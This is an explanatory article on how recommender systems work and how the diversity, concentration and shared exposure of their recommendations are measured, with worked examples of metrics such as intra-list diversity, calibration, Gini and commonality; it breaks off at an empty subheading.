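# Homogeneity and Diversity in Recommender Systems: How They Are Measured and What They Do for Users and the Public

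## What does it mean for recommendations to be homogeneous?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each. Recommender systems choose the videos on the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the posts in X and LinkedIn feeds, and the products Amazon suggests, because these services have far more items than anyone could browse. In 1979, the computer scientist Elaine Rich built an early one, Grundy, which asked people about themselves, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to suit. Current systems ask few questions and instead infer taste from what people click, watch, buy and skip.

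Critics often call recommendations homogeneous, but they mean different things by it. On a music service, one listener may keep getting the same kind of song, different listeners may get the same songs, or a few songs may get most of the plays while the rest of the catalogue is rarely heard. A change that fixes one of these problems can worsen another, partly because of how recommenders work.

### From catalogue to screen

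Most large recommenders work in stages. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough method then narrows what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 candidates that might interest the user. This step is called candidate retrieval or candidate generation. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score, then adjusts the order before showing the top items.

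Later stages of a recommender system can only choose from the posts that retrieval gathers, so they cannot add variety that those posts lack. In *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Bekavac and Mayer found that the code X released in 2025 gathers about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the "For You" feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the system finds through models of the user's interests and interactions.

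Scoring then turns predicted behaviour into a single number. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the rule in the code that X published in 2023. For each post, a model predicts the probability p that the user will take each of several actions, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds up the results: S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply, a 3% chance of a retweet and a 10% chance of a like. It scores 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35. A second post, with chances of 0.5%, 5% and 30%, scores about 0.27 and ranks lower. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the first post now scores 0.18 and the second about 0.23. The order flips, with the same predictions, because the company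 changed its judgement of how much a reply is worth.

Weights can also be negative. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists blocking, muting and reporting an author among the actions that push a post down.

A score of this kind rates one item at a time, so variety has to come from a later step. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a political story that causes outrage. Every post about it scores well, so posts about it can fill the top of the list. X designed its ranking model so that candidate posts can't influence one another's scores, which keeps the scores consistent and lets the company store them for reuse. A later step lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears, though ten different authors can still post about the same football match. Platforms have a commercial reason to make such adjustments, according to *Recommender Systems 101* (2025),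 a primer from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology-policy centre, because a less varied feed may hold attention better in the short term but spoil the experience over a longer one.

The user's response to the finished list then becomes training data. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* that LinkedIn updates its feed models every day with new interactions. Yesterday's recommendations therefore influence what the models learn today, which is called a feedback loop.

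Some newer systems merge the stages. OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, replaces separate retrieval and ranking with one generative model. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that OneRec's running cost is 10.6% of the older design's. Merging the stages is still less common than keeping them separate. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), generative recommenders are commonly used for retrieval, and a separate ranker makes the final choice.

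### Learning from similar people

Many of the predictions in this pipeline use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the behaviour of similar users. Suppose Ana and Ben have both enjoyed the same eight films, and Ben has also enjoyed a ninth that Ana has not seen. The system can suggest the ninth film to Ana without any information about its plot, genre or director. The main alternative, content-based filtering, uses such attributes to find items similar to those a user already liked. Most services combine the two.

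Large platforms rarely compare users pair by pair. X's retrieval model, for example, turns each user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

Collaborative filtering can widen Ana's viewing, because Ben's ninth film may belong to a genre she has never tried. But it also draws people with overlapping histories towards each other's choices, and it has little data on items that almost nobody has seen. Popularity is hard to do without, even in highly personalized systems. Hertel and colleagues report that when LinkedIn's engineers built a model around each member's own history, they could drop about 80% of the older model's input signals, but the popularity of a post remained crucial because one member's history does not reveal it.

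Platforms decide whether to adopt a change by running a randomised experiment, or A/B test. They randomly assign some users to the new version, leave the others on the old one, and compare the two groups' behaviour. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them is evidence of the change's effect. In LinkedIn's test, the new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and the number of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%.

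*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, points out a problem with using these tests to study homogeneity, which is that people in the control group also react to the choices of people in the treatment group. If a new ranker turns a song into a hit, the song's play count rises on everybody's screen, so comparing the groups will understate the ranker's effect on the market as a whole. Slow effects are also easy to miss. KGI's *Better Feeds*, a report on recommender policy, recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more and publish the results, which outsiders seldom see now.

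### Repetition, similarity and concentration

Pappalardo and colleagues found that researchers use "diversity" to mean the range of things one person consumes, the range of people who consume one item, or the variety of consumption across a whole system. A report that diversity fell therefore means little unless readers know which of these the researcher measured.

How homogeneous recommendations are depends mainly on three quantities. Individual diversity is how varied the items one person sees or consumes are, and repetition lowers it. Shared exposure is how much different people see or consume the same items or topics, and researchers call an increase in it user homogenisation. Aggregate diversity is how widely all users' combined attention is spread over the catalogue, and it falls when a few items get most of that attention.

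The items recommended to each user can be similar to one another even when different users are recommended different items. Suppose a village librarian packs a bag of ten books each month for each of a hundred households. Half the households like crime novels and half like gardening. Every household gets ten books on its favourite subject, and no two bags share a title. Each bag covers only one subject, but together the bags contain a thousand different books.

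Then the librarian, who has bought plenty of extra copies, decides to broaden people's reading and gives every household the library's ten most popular books, including a thriller, a gardening guide, a cookbook and a biography. Each bag is now more varied than before, but all the bags are identical, and 990 of the thousand books stay on the shelf. Individual diversity has risen, while shared exposure is complete and aggregate diversity has fallen sharply.

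Similarity between people and concentration on a few titles are closely tied when we compare exact titles, because if ten books account for all the loans, the households' bags must overlap. But people can read the same kind of book without borrowing the same few titles. If the librarian sends every household ten crime novels, a different ten to each, the whole village is reading crime fiction while a thousand titles still circulate. Whether the village has become homogeneous therefore depends on whether we count titles or subjects.

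Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, similarly distinguish variety within a user's consumption from difference between users. Either can be high or low, which gives four cases. Users may all consume the same narrow range of content, each consume a different narrow range, all consume the same broad mix, or each consume a broad mix with a different centre. Earlier studies had treated homogenisation and filter bubbles as a trade-off, in which less of one meant more of the other. Measuring variety and difference separately allows for a recommender that, in principle, makes people's consumption both broader and more distinctive.

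### Isolation and sameness

Public debate about these systems began with the fear that they would isolate people. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "Daily Me" for a newspaper that software would assemble for a single reader. Negroponte thought this would be convenient, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Republic.com* (2001) that citizens who filter out everything but their own interests lose the chance encounters and common experiences on which self-government depends. Sunstein later called the result an information cocoon.

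In both versions the reader does the choosing. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, instead blamed the software in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), which warned that personalisation narrows what people see without their asking or knowing. Pariser had asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. One friend's first page of results had prominent links about the uprising, and another's had none. The journalist Jacob Weisberg then tried other searches with five people of differing politics and found only minor differences between their results. Both tests were far too small to settle the matter, and researchers still disagree about how to define a filter bubble or how common they are.

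The opposite fear is that recommenders steer everyone to the same hits. Anwar and colleagues trace this fear through research that includes an experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, in which people chose songs to download. When people could see how popular each song was, the gap between successful and unsuccessful songs widened. A recommender that learns from past choices can reproduce this effect for millions of people, because it becomes more likely to recommend an item as more people choose it.

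Both fears can be justified at once, because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose the village librarian gives every crime reader the same ten crime novels and every gardener the same ten gardening books. A crime reader and a gardener then have no books in common to talk about, as Sunstein and Pariser feared. But any two crime readers borrow identical books, and twenty titles account for every loan in the village.

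In research on recommenders, too, users can become more alike without each person's consumption becoming narrower. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) cites evidence that recommenders can increase the variety of what a person consumes, while in its own theoretical model users grow more alike. Anwar and colleagues built a simulation in which each user has a favourite genre and each item has a genre and a quality. In every round, each user picks the unseen item that looks best, based on noisy impressions and the system's recommendation. Recommendations based on past consumption drew users with different tastes towards the same blockbusters, but variety within each user's consumption hardly changed. The researchers measured the filter bubble by dividing the difference between users by the variety within them, so by their measure it had weakened, although people's own consumption was scarcely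 broader. The simulation shows that this outcome is possible, but finding out how often it happens requires data from real platforms.

The two fears also have opposite remedies. When a platform shows everyone the same major news story, it restores some of the common experience that Sunstein thought democracy needed, but it also concentrates attention on one item.

### Engagement and welfare

The scores and experiments described above mostly rely on engagement, which is recorded use such as clicks, streams or watch time. User welfare is how well off people are by their own considered standards, and researchers approximate it with surveys, retention, informed choices or willingness to pay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a deliberate one. If the next item appeals to the impulsive side, the user stays on the platform regardless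 of what the deliberate side prefers, so engagement may rise whether welfare improves or declines.

There is some evidence of a gap in practice. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and examined their feeds. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts in line with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). This is weaker evidence about welfare, since a post that offends someone's values may still be worth reading.

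Engagement is still informative. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product over months or years probably find some value in it, and that ranking by engagement often makes a better product. Long-term return is better evidence of value than a click, but it can mislead when people return out of a habit they would rather not have. KGI's *Long Term User Value* (2025) therefore recommends asking users directly whether they regret the time they spent.

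## How is the diversity of one person's recommendations measured?

A list of ten crime novels is less varied than a list that mixes thrillers, cookbooks and gardening guides. To compare millions of recommendation lists, researchers need to express this variety as a number. Castells and Jannach (2023) note in *Recommender Systems* that the number has to describe the list as a whole.

Several common measures of a whole list's diversity can rank the same two lists in opposite orders. A list of five films, with three thrillers, a comedy and a documentary, illustrates how the measures differ.

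### Pairs and shares

The most common measure is intra-list diversity, the average dissimilarity of all pairs of items in the list. If d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, and the list has n items, then

ILD = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

The divisor is the number of pairs, which is ten for five films. Suppose the distance between two films is 0 if they share a genre and 1 if they don't. The three thrillers form three pairs, which add 0 each, and the other seven pairs add 1 each, so intra-list diversity is 7/10 = 0.7. This means that two different films picked at random from the list have a 70% chance of belonging to different genres.

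Many papers report the opposite measure, intra-list similarity, for which a high value means a repetitive list. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, credit Ziegler and colleagues' 2005 work on book recommendations with popularising it. Ziegler's team added up the similarities, whereas most researchers now average them. A sum grows with the length of the list, so values from the two versions aren't comparable.

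Category entropy starts from shares instead of pairs. If p(g) is the share of the list that belongs to genre g, then

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

With genre shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464, or about 1.37 bits. Entropy is 0 when every item belongs to one genre and highest when the genres have equal shares. For five films in five genres, the maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a figure that is easier to interpret. Here 2^1.37 is about 2.6, so the list is as varied as one with 2.6 equally common genres.

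Entropy depends only on each category's share, not on how different the categories are. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) compare a person who listens equally often to two Beatles songs with one who listens equally often to a funk song and a Gregorian chant. If each song counts as its own category, both people have an entropy of 1 bit. Intra-list diversity is higher for the second person if the distance function puts the funk song and the chant farther apart than the two Beatles songs.

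### Comparing the list with the person's history

Intra-list diversity and entropy stay the same whoever receives the list. Calibration depends on the recipient. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, proposed comparing the mix of categories in a user's recommendations with the mix in that user's past consumption. Steck's measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity from information theory:

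KL(p‖q) = Σ p(g) log₂ (p(g)/q(g))

Here p(g) is genre g's share of the user's history and q(g) is its share of the recommended list. The divergence is 0 when the two mixes match and grows as the list leaves out genres the user has often chosen.

Suppose Clara's past viewing is 60% thrillers, 20% comedies and 20% documentaries. The example list has exactly these shares, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the list is perfectly calibrated. Replacing two of the thrillers with a romance and a western raises intra-list diversity from 0.7 to its maximum of 1, but it also cuts thrillers from 60% to 20% of the list and raises the divergence to 0.6 × log₂ 3, or about 0.95 bits. An engineer would therefore send Clara the five-genre list to maximize intra-list diversity, but the original to maximize calibration.

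| List for Clara | Intra-list diversity | Entropy | Divergence from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three thrillers, a comedy, a documentary | 0.7 | 1.37 bits | 0 |
| One film from each of five genres | 1.0 | 2.32 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Five thrillers | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The value is infinite because the five thrillers include no comedies, so the formula divides by zero. Steck avoids this by blending a little of the history into the list's shares before comparing them, and *Introducing a Framework and a Decision Protocol to Calibrate Recommender Systems* (2022) does the same. With 1% history in the blend, the five thrillers score about 2.2 bits. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both mixes with their average. It is always finite, and for the five thrillers it is about 0.24 bits.

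Calculating the divergence requires first deciding how to count each genre's share. A film often has several genres, and *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reports that the usual solution is to split it evenly among them, so that a comic thriller counts as half a comedy and half a thriller. The paper also notes that old preferences may no longer matter, and *Beyond Static Calibration* (2024) reports early experiments in which allowing for changing tastes made the measurement more precise. If Clara watched all those documentaries for a course that ended years ago, the relevant history is 75% thrillers and 25% comedies, and the same list has a divergence of 0.32 bits.

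A perfectly calibrated list can be monotonous. For someone who has only watched thrillers, the best-calibrated list of five is all thrillers and has an intra-list diversity of 0. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration can reduce diversity for such users.

A list can also be compared with a target other than the user's history. In news, *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) separates descriptive diversity, which is variety of any kind, from normative diversity, which serves a democratic aim such as including more voices and opinions. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which editors can set a target mix, such as equal numbers of mentions for two political parties. A reader who has only read about one party would then get a list that meets the editors' target but is badly calibrated by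 Steck's measure, because it doesn't match what they have read.

### Novelty and serendipity

A varied list can still consist of items the user already knows. Novelty measures how unfamiliar the items are, and its simplest versions use popularity as a stand-in for familiarity. *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, 2024) defines an item's novelty as 1 minus the share of users who have rated it. A film that 900 of 1,000 users have rated scores 0.1, and one that ten have rated scores 0.99. The list's novelty is the average of its items' scores. Another common formula takes −log₂ of the share, which spreads obscure items further apart. A film that half of all users have rated then scores 1 bit, and one that a single user in 1,024 has rated scores 10 bits.

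Five obscure thrillers therefore score high on novelty and 0 on intra-list diversity. But Clara may already know an obscure film and not know a famous one, so a film's popularity doesn't show whether it is new to her. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring how different each item is from those in the user's own history.

Serendipity also requires that the user welcome the surprise. Researchers have no agreed formula for it. They typically draw up the list that an unimaginative recommender would produce, such as the most popular films in the user's favourite genre, and count the recommended items the user likes that are not on that list. If two of Clara's five films would surprise her and she enjoys one of those two, serendipity is 1/5 = 0.2. The result depends on how unimaginative the comparison recommender is. It also depends on whether Clara liked the film, which can't be known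 from old data if she has never come across it.

Researchers can ask people directly, but questionnaires don't clearly separate the concepts either. For example, *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026), a study of a film-recommending chatbot, counts surprise as part of perceived novelty.

### Generalists and specialists

Genre labels are crude, and a month of listening on Spotify contains far more items than a recommendation list. To measure how varied people's listening is, Anderson and colleagues used an embedding, which gives each song a position in space as a list of 40 numbers. Spotify trained the embedding on more than 850 million playlists with word2vec, a method developed for text, treating playlists as documents and songs as words. The model learns to predict a song from its neighbours in a playlist, so songs that often share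 playlists end up close together.

The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, then takes two steps to compute. The first is to average the positions of all the songs a person played, counting each song as many times as the person played it. The second is to compute the cosine similarity between each song's position and this average, and take the mean, again weighted by plays. Cosine similarity is 1 when two positions lie in the same direction from the origin and 0 when they lie at right angles. A high GS-score means the songs cluster together, so specialists score high and generalists score low.

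If a listener in a two-dimensional space splits their time equally between a song at (1, 0) and a song at (0, 1), their average position is (0.5, 0.5). This lies at 45 degrees to each song, so the GS-score is the cosine of 45 degrees, about 0.71. When all songs are equally far from the origin, the square of the GS-score equals the average similarity of every pair of plays, including each play paired with itself. The score is therefore closely related to intra-list similarity, but it is much quicker to compute for a long history because it doesn't require comparing every pair of songs.

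Anderson and colleagues calculated the score for more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. Its correlation with the entropy of users' genres was −0.77, negative because a high GS-score means narrow listening, so the two measures mostly agree on who listens widely. Scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between one month and the next and 0.56 after a year, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting habit. Listeners might not recognise that habit as variety, however, because the distances come from playlists. If people often put chant and ambient electronica on the same playlists for studying, the two will be close together however different they sound.

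### What the numbers depend on

The measured diversity of a list can depend on which features are used to compare its items. Before their user study, Dokoupil and colleagues calculated six measures of diversity for the top ten recommendations of 1,000 users on each of two datasets, one of books and one of films. One measure calculated the distance between items from descriptive tags, and another calculated it from users' ratings. These two measures had a correlation of 0.6 across the book lists but 0.0 across the film lists, so the diversity of a film list's tags did not help predict the diversity of its ratings. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025), a paper about language datasets, recommends comparing measures in this way because measures of the same thing should agree.

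The distance function affects intra-list diversity even when the features stay fixed. If a crime film replaces the documentary in the example and distances are still either 0 or 1, intra-list diversity stays at 0.7, because the crime film is treated as no more similar to a thriller than the documentary was. If the distance between crime films and thrillers is set at 0.2 instead, the total over the ten pairs falls from 7 to 4.6, and intra-list diversity falls to 0.46. Entropy is 1.37 bits in both cases.

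A list's length also affects its scores. Doubling the example to six thrillers, two comedies and two documentaries keeps the same mix, but 28 of the 45 pairs now differ, so intra-list diversity drops from 0.7 to 0.62. In a short list, changing one film can change the score sharply. Swapping one of the three thrillers in the original five-film list for a romance raises intra-list diversity from 0.7 to 0.9. And since each film is a fifth of that list, no list of five single-genre films can exactly match a history of 65% thrillers and 35% comedies. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), which examines measures of how well recommendations fit a user's taste for popular items, argues that a reliable measure should barely change when one very popular item enters or leaves the list.

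The standard formulas also give the same result for any order of the items, although people may never scroll to the end. Someone who looks at only the first three films sees one genre if the three thrillers come first, but three if the list opens with a thriller, a comedy and the documentary. *Recommender Systems* (2012) describes a version of intra-list similarity that gives less weight to items further down the list. Calibration can also give more weight to higher positions, but *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) observes that Steck offers little guidance on choosing the weights.

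### Do the numbers match what people perceive?

Jesse and colleagues complain that most work on diversity assumes, without checking, that the chosen formula agrees with human perception. That assumption failed in a small way in *FedFlex* (2025), a trial with Netflix recommendations in which the researchers reordered lists to add variety. Intra-list diversity rose slightly with one recommendation model and stayed level with another, yet both sets of reordered lists introduced genres new to the users.

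Jesse and colleagues tested the assumption in four online studies, with 531 participants who passed attention checks. Each participant saw three lists of seven films or seven recipes and rated how diverse each list was on a five-point scale. In two studies, the researchers computed similarity from item vectors learned from ratings. In the other two, they used genres for films, and ingredients and cooking directions for recipes. The table compares the average ratings for the lists whose items were least and most similar according to the formula. It leaves out some extra lists that the researchers built by hand.

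| What similarity was based on | Participants | Least similar list | Most similar list | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, item vectors | 223 | 4.05 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Recipes, item vectors | 195 | 4.31 | 4.22 | No |
| Films, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 3.82 | No |
| Recipes, ingredients and directions | 58 | 4.02 | 3.46 | Yes |

The vectors worked only for films, and the descriptions only for recipes. The failure of genres is the most surprising result, because participants named genre most often when asked how they had judged the films. But with only 55 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The vectors may have failed for recipes because the computed similarities ranged only from 0.38 to 0.44, which left little difference to notice. Participants did notice extreme cases, giving low diversity ratings to a list of Batman films and a list of muffin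 recipes.

Participants also rated the most dissimilar pair in a list as less alike than the list as a whole. This suggests that they consider more than that pair when judging a list, and gives some support to the formula's averaging over all pairs. Rearranging the items made no detectable difference to the ratings. An earlier study by Ge and colleagues had suggested that order matters, but it used twelve-item lists and larger clusters of similar films.

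Dokoupil and colleagues ran a harder test with 216 people, using lists generated for each participant's own taste in films or books. First, participants saw three lists of eight items and picked the most diverse. An algorithm had added the same modest amount of variety to each list, measuring variety by genre for one, by plot summary for another and by users' ratings for the third. The genre list got 101 votes, the plot list 72 and the ratings list 43. Participants then placed lists along a scale from least to most diverse. They rated the list with more added variety as more diverse in 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 70% when the algorithm had added little variety to one list and a great deal to the other.

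Combining measures helped only to a limited extent. The researchers used six diversity measures, plus the assumption that a less relevant list is more diverse. Even when all seven agreed on which of two lists was more diverse, people chose the other list 28% of the time.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "diverse". In the same study, 59% of participants took diverse recommendations to mean a very mixed selection, while 33% took them to mean items unlike those they had consumed before, which is closer to novelty. A lifelong reader of romances who gets five thrillers might call the list diverse, even though its intra-list diversity is 0. People may also confuse variety with a poor fit. When participants picked the most diverse list, low predicted relevance was as good a predictor of their choices as any of the diversity measures. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found a similar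 pattern for product recommendations, where ratings of relevance and diversity were negatively correlated.

How well a computed measure of diversity matches people's judgments also depends on their expertise. In *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2021) asked 115 people, most of them from Europe or North America, to compare pairs of four-track lists and choose the more diverse. The researchers computed distances between tracks from audio features such as tempo and mood. In all four pairs, most people chose the list with the larger average distance, but the majorities were 89% and 85% for the two pairs with obvious differences and 76% and 58% for the two subtler ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement with the computed distances was 0.63 among the participants who knew least about electronic music, 0.65 among those with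 middling knowledge and 0.48 among those who knew most. Experts may hear differences that the audio features don't capture.

In another comparison from the study, one list had four tracks by white men and the other had four tracks by white artists who were not men. The two lists scored the same on the researchers' formula for variety in the artists' attributes, and their audio features did not differ significantly. Yet 72% of participants judged the list without men to be more diverse. They were apparently comparing it with what is usual in electronic music, whereas the formula only averages the distances between items in a list.

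One response is to let people set the level of variety themselves. Robinson, in *People know how diverse their music recommendations should be; why don’t we?*, concludes from several user studies that listeners have a clear idea of what diversity in music recommendations means to them. In *User insights on diversity in music recommendation lists*, 17 people tried a slider that made their recommendations more or less diverse by re-ranking them. The designer of such a slider still has to choose how to measure diversity.

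Even a measure that matches users' perceptions describes only what the system offers. In the 2026 chatbot study, entropy, intra-list diversity and a third index showed consistent trends, but the researchers found no significant association between the range of genres in the recommended lists and how varied each person's selections from them were.

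## How are coverage, concentration and shared exposure measured?

A list's intra-list diversity is the same whether a service sends it to one person or to a million. Researchers therefore have to compare many users' lists to find out whether people see the same things or whether a few items get most of the attention.

Suppose a service has nine films: three thrillers, three comedies and three documentaries. It recommends three of them to each of its three users, Ana, Ben and Clara. System A gives everyone the same thriller, the same comedy and the same documentary. System B gives Ana all the thrillers, Ben all the comedies and Clara all the documentaries. System C gives each user one film from each genre and never gives two users the same film.

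### How widely recommendations spread

Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that a system recommends to at least one user:

coverage = (number of different items recommended) ÷ (number of items in the catalogue)

System A recommends three of the nine films, so its coverage is 3/9. Systems B and C recommend all nine.

Coverage counts an item in full even if only one person sees it. If the service grew to 1,000 users, it could send System A's three films to 998 of them, three of the remaining films to another user, and the final three to the last user. Coverage would then be 9/9, although 998 lists would be identical. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, describe a stricter version that counts an item only when it reaches a certain number of users. With a minimum of ten users, coverage in this example would fall back to 3/9.

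Random recommendations score high on coverage too. If a service with 10,000 items recommends ten at random to each of 5,000 users, the chance that no one is shown a particular item is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. Coverage will be about 99.3%, though few users are likely to want what they get, so a high coverage figure is hard to interpret without a measure of how well the recommendations suit people.

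The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes account of how often each item appears. If xᵢ is the number of users who are recommended item i, and the catalogue has n items, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of items) ÷ (n × sum of all xᵢ)

In System A, three films have 3 recommendations each and six have none. Eighteen pairs of films differ in their number of recommendations, each by 3, so G = 54 ÷ (9 × 9) = 0.67. In Systems B and C, every film has one recommendation and G is 0. The service with 1,000 users has a Gini coefficient of 0.66, almost the same as System A, so the coefficient shows concentration that coverage does not.

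The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is item i's share of all recommendations. System A has an HHI of 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, and Systems B and C each have an HHI of 9 × (1/9)² = 0.11. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally recommended items that would produce the same concentration, which is three for System A and nine for Systems B and C.

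Adding items that are never recommended raises the Gini coefficient but doesn't change the HHI. If the service buys 91 old films and recommends none of them, System A's Gini coefficient rises from 0.67 to 0.97, because three films out of 100 now get all the recommendations. Its HHI stays at 0.33. A platform that enlarges its archive can therefore look much more unequal by the Gini coefficient even if its recommendations stay the same.

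Papers differ in what they apply the Gini coefficient to and in whether a higher value means more or less equality. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* lists an inverse version, for which a higher value means more equality. Heitz and colleagues use the ordinary version but apply it to the categories, sentiments and political parties in the recommended articles. A low value for parties means that they get similar amounts of space, but a few articles could still be getting most of the readers.

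### How much users share

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two users' lists:

J = (number of items on both lists) ÷ (number of items on at least one list)

The Jaccard index (J) runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If Ana and Ben each get three films and share one, their lists contain five different films, so J = 1/5 = 0.2. Researchers can average the index over all pairs of users to get a figure for a whole population.

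| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 3/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| HHI | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Overlap of items (Jaccard) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap of genres (Jaccard) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Systems B and C have the same coverage, Gini coefficient, HHI and item overlap, so those four figures can't distinguish them, even though Ana gets only thrillers from System B and a mix of genres from System C. System C's users also still share genres. Ana and Ben are each recommended a different comedy, so they could talk about comedies in general but not about a particular one.

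When the number of users and the length of their lists are fixed, overlap of exact items rises with concentration, as it did in the village library. If m users each get k items, the average number of items that two users have in common is

(m × k² × HHI − k) ÷ (m − 1)

For System A this gives (3 × 9 × 1/3 − 3) ÷ 2 = 3, and for the others it gives 0.

### Three meanings of cohesion

"Cohesion" has three meanings in discussions of recommenders. A list is cohesive when its items resemble one another. An audience is cohesive when it has shared exposure, meaning that its members see the same items or topics. Social cohesion is trust and goodwill between the groups in a society.

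A measure of list cohesion, shared exposure or trust is not evidence about the other two. System B has the most cohesive lists of the three systems, yet its users have no items in common. System A has complete shared exposure, but the table doesn't show whether Ana trusts Ben. Researchers would have to ask them or observe how they treat each other. Millions of people can watch the same inflammatory broadcast and trust one another less afterward.

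Researchers sometimes switch between these meanings without saying so. Heitz and colleagues introduce their software by describing recommenders as a foundation for public cohesion, but they test it by calculating properties of lists from existing news datasets. Finding out whether varied recommendations change political attitudes requires experiments on people.

### Commonality

Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues wanted a measure of shared exposure that also rewards variety (*Commonality in Recommender Systems*, 2023). They drew on two principles of public service broadcasters such as the BBC, which are supposed to reach everyone and offer a wide range of content. In their view, both principles support "cultural citizenship", which includes the right of different groups to see their cultures represented with dignity.

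Commonality is the probability that every user becomes familiar with the categories of work that editors want to promote. Editors first choose these categories, such as films by women or films from West Africa.

The next step estimates how familiar one user becomes with a category. The researchers assume that people read down a ranked list and that, after each item, they continue with probability γ. The chance of stopping at position k is then (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). If R(k) is the share of the category's items that appear in the first k positions, the user's familiarity is the average of R(k) over all possible stopping points:

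familiarity = Σ (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) × R(k)

Suppose the catalogue has two West African films and γ is 0.5. Everyone sees position 1, half of users reach position 2 and a quarter reach position 3. If the two films are in positions 1 and 3 of a long list, familiarity is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or about 0.63. If they are in positions 3 and 4, it is about 0.19.

The researchers then multiply all users' familiarity scores to get commonality, whereas most other measures average users' scores. Three users with a familiarity of 0.5 each have a commonality of 0.125. If two of them rise to 0.9 and the third falls to 0.1, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.63 but commonality falls to 0.081. One neglected user can greatly lower the score because the researchers don't want a system to make up for ignoring some people by serving others well. With thousands of users, the product is too small for computers to handle accurately,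 so the researchers add the logarithms of the scores instead, which ranks systems in the same order.

Finally, the researchers combine the categories by ranking the systems within each one and adding up each system's ranks, so the lowest total is best. A system's final score therefore depends on which other systems are in the comparison.

Systems A and C both show each user one documentary out of three. If editors promote documentaries, each system has a commonality of (1/3)³, or about 0.04, ignoring the order of the lists. System B scores 0 because Ana and Ben get no documentaries. System C ties with System A, even though its users have no documentary in common, because the formula measures familiarity with the category, not with particular films.

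The method is crude in some ways. It assumes that all users start with the same knowledge of a category and see just one list. It also makes large categories hard to cover. One good recommendation covers half of a two-film category, but a list made up entirely of films by women may cover only a small fraction of those in the catalogue. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that raising the score could mean showing enthusiasts even more of what they already have plenty of.

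#### How commonality relates to other measures

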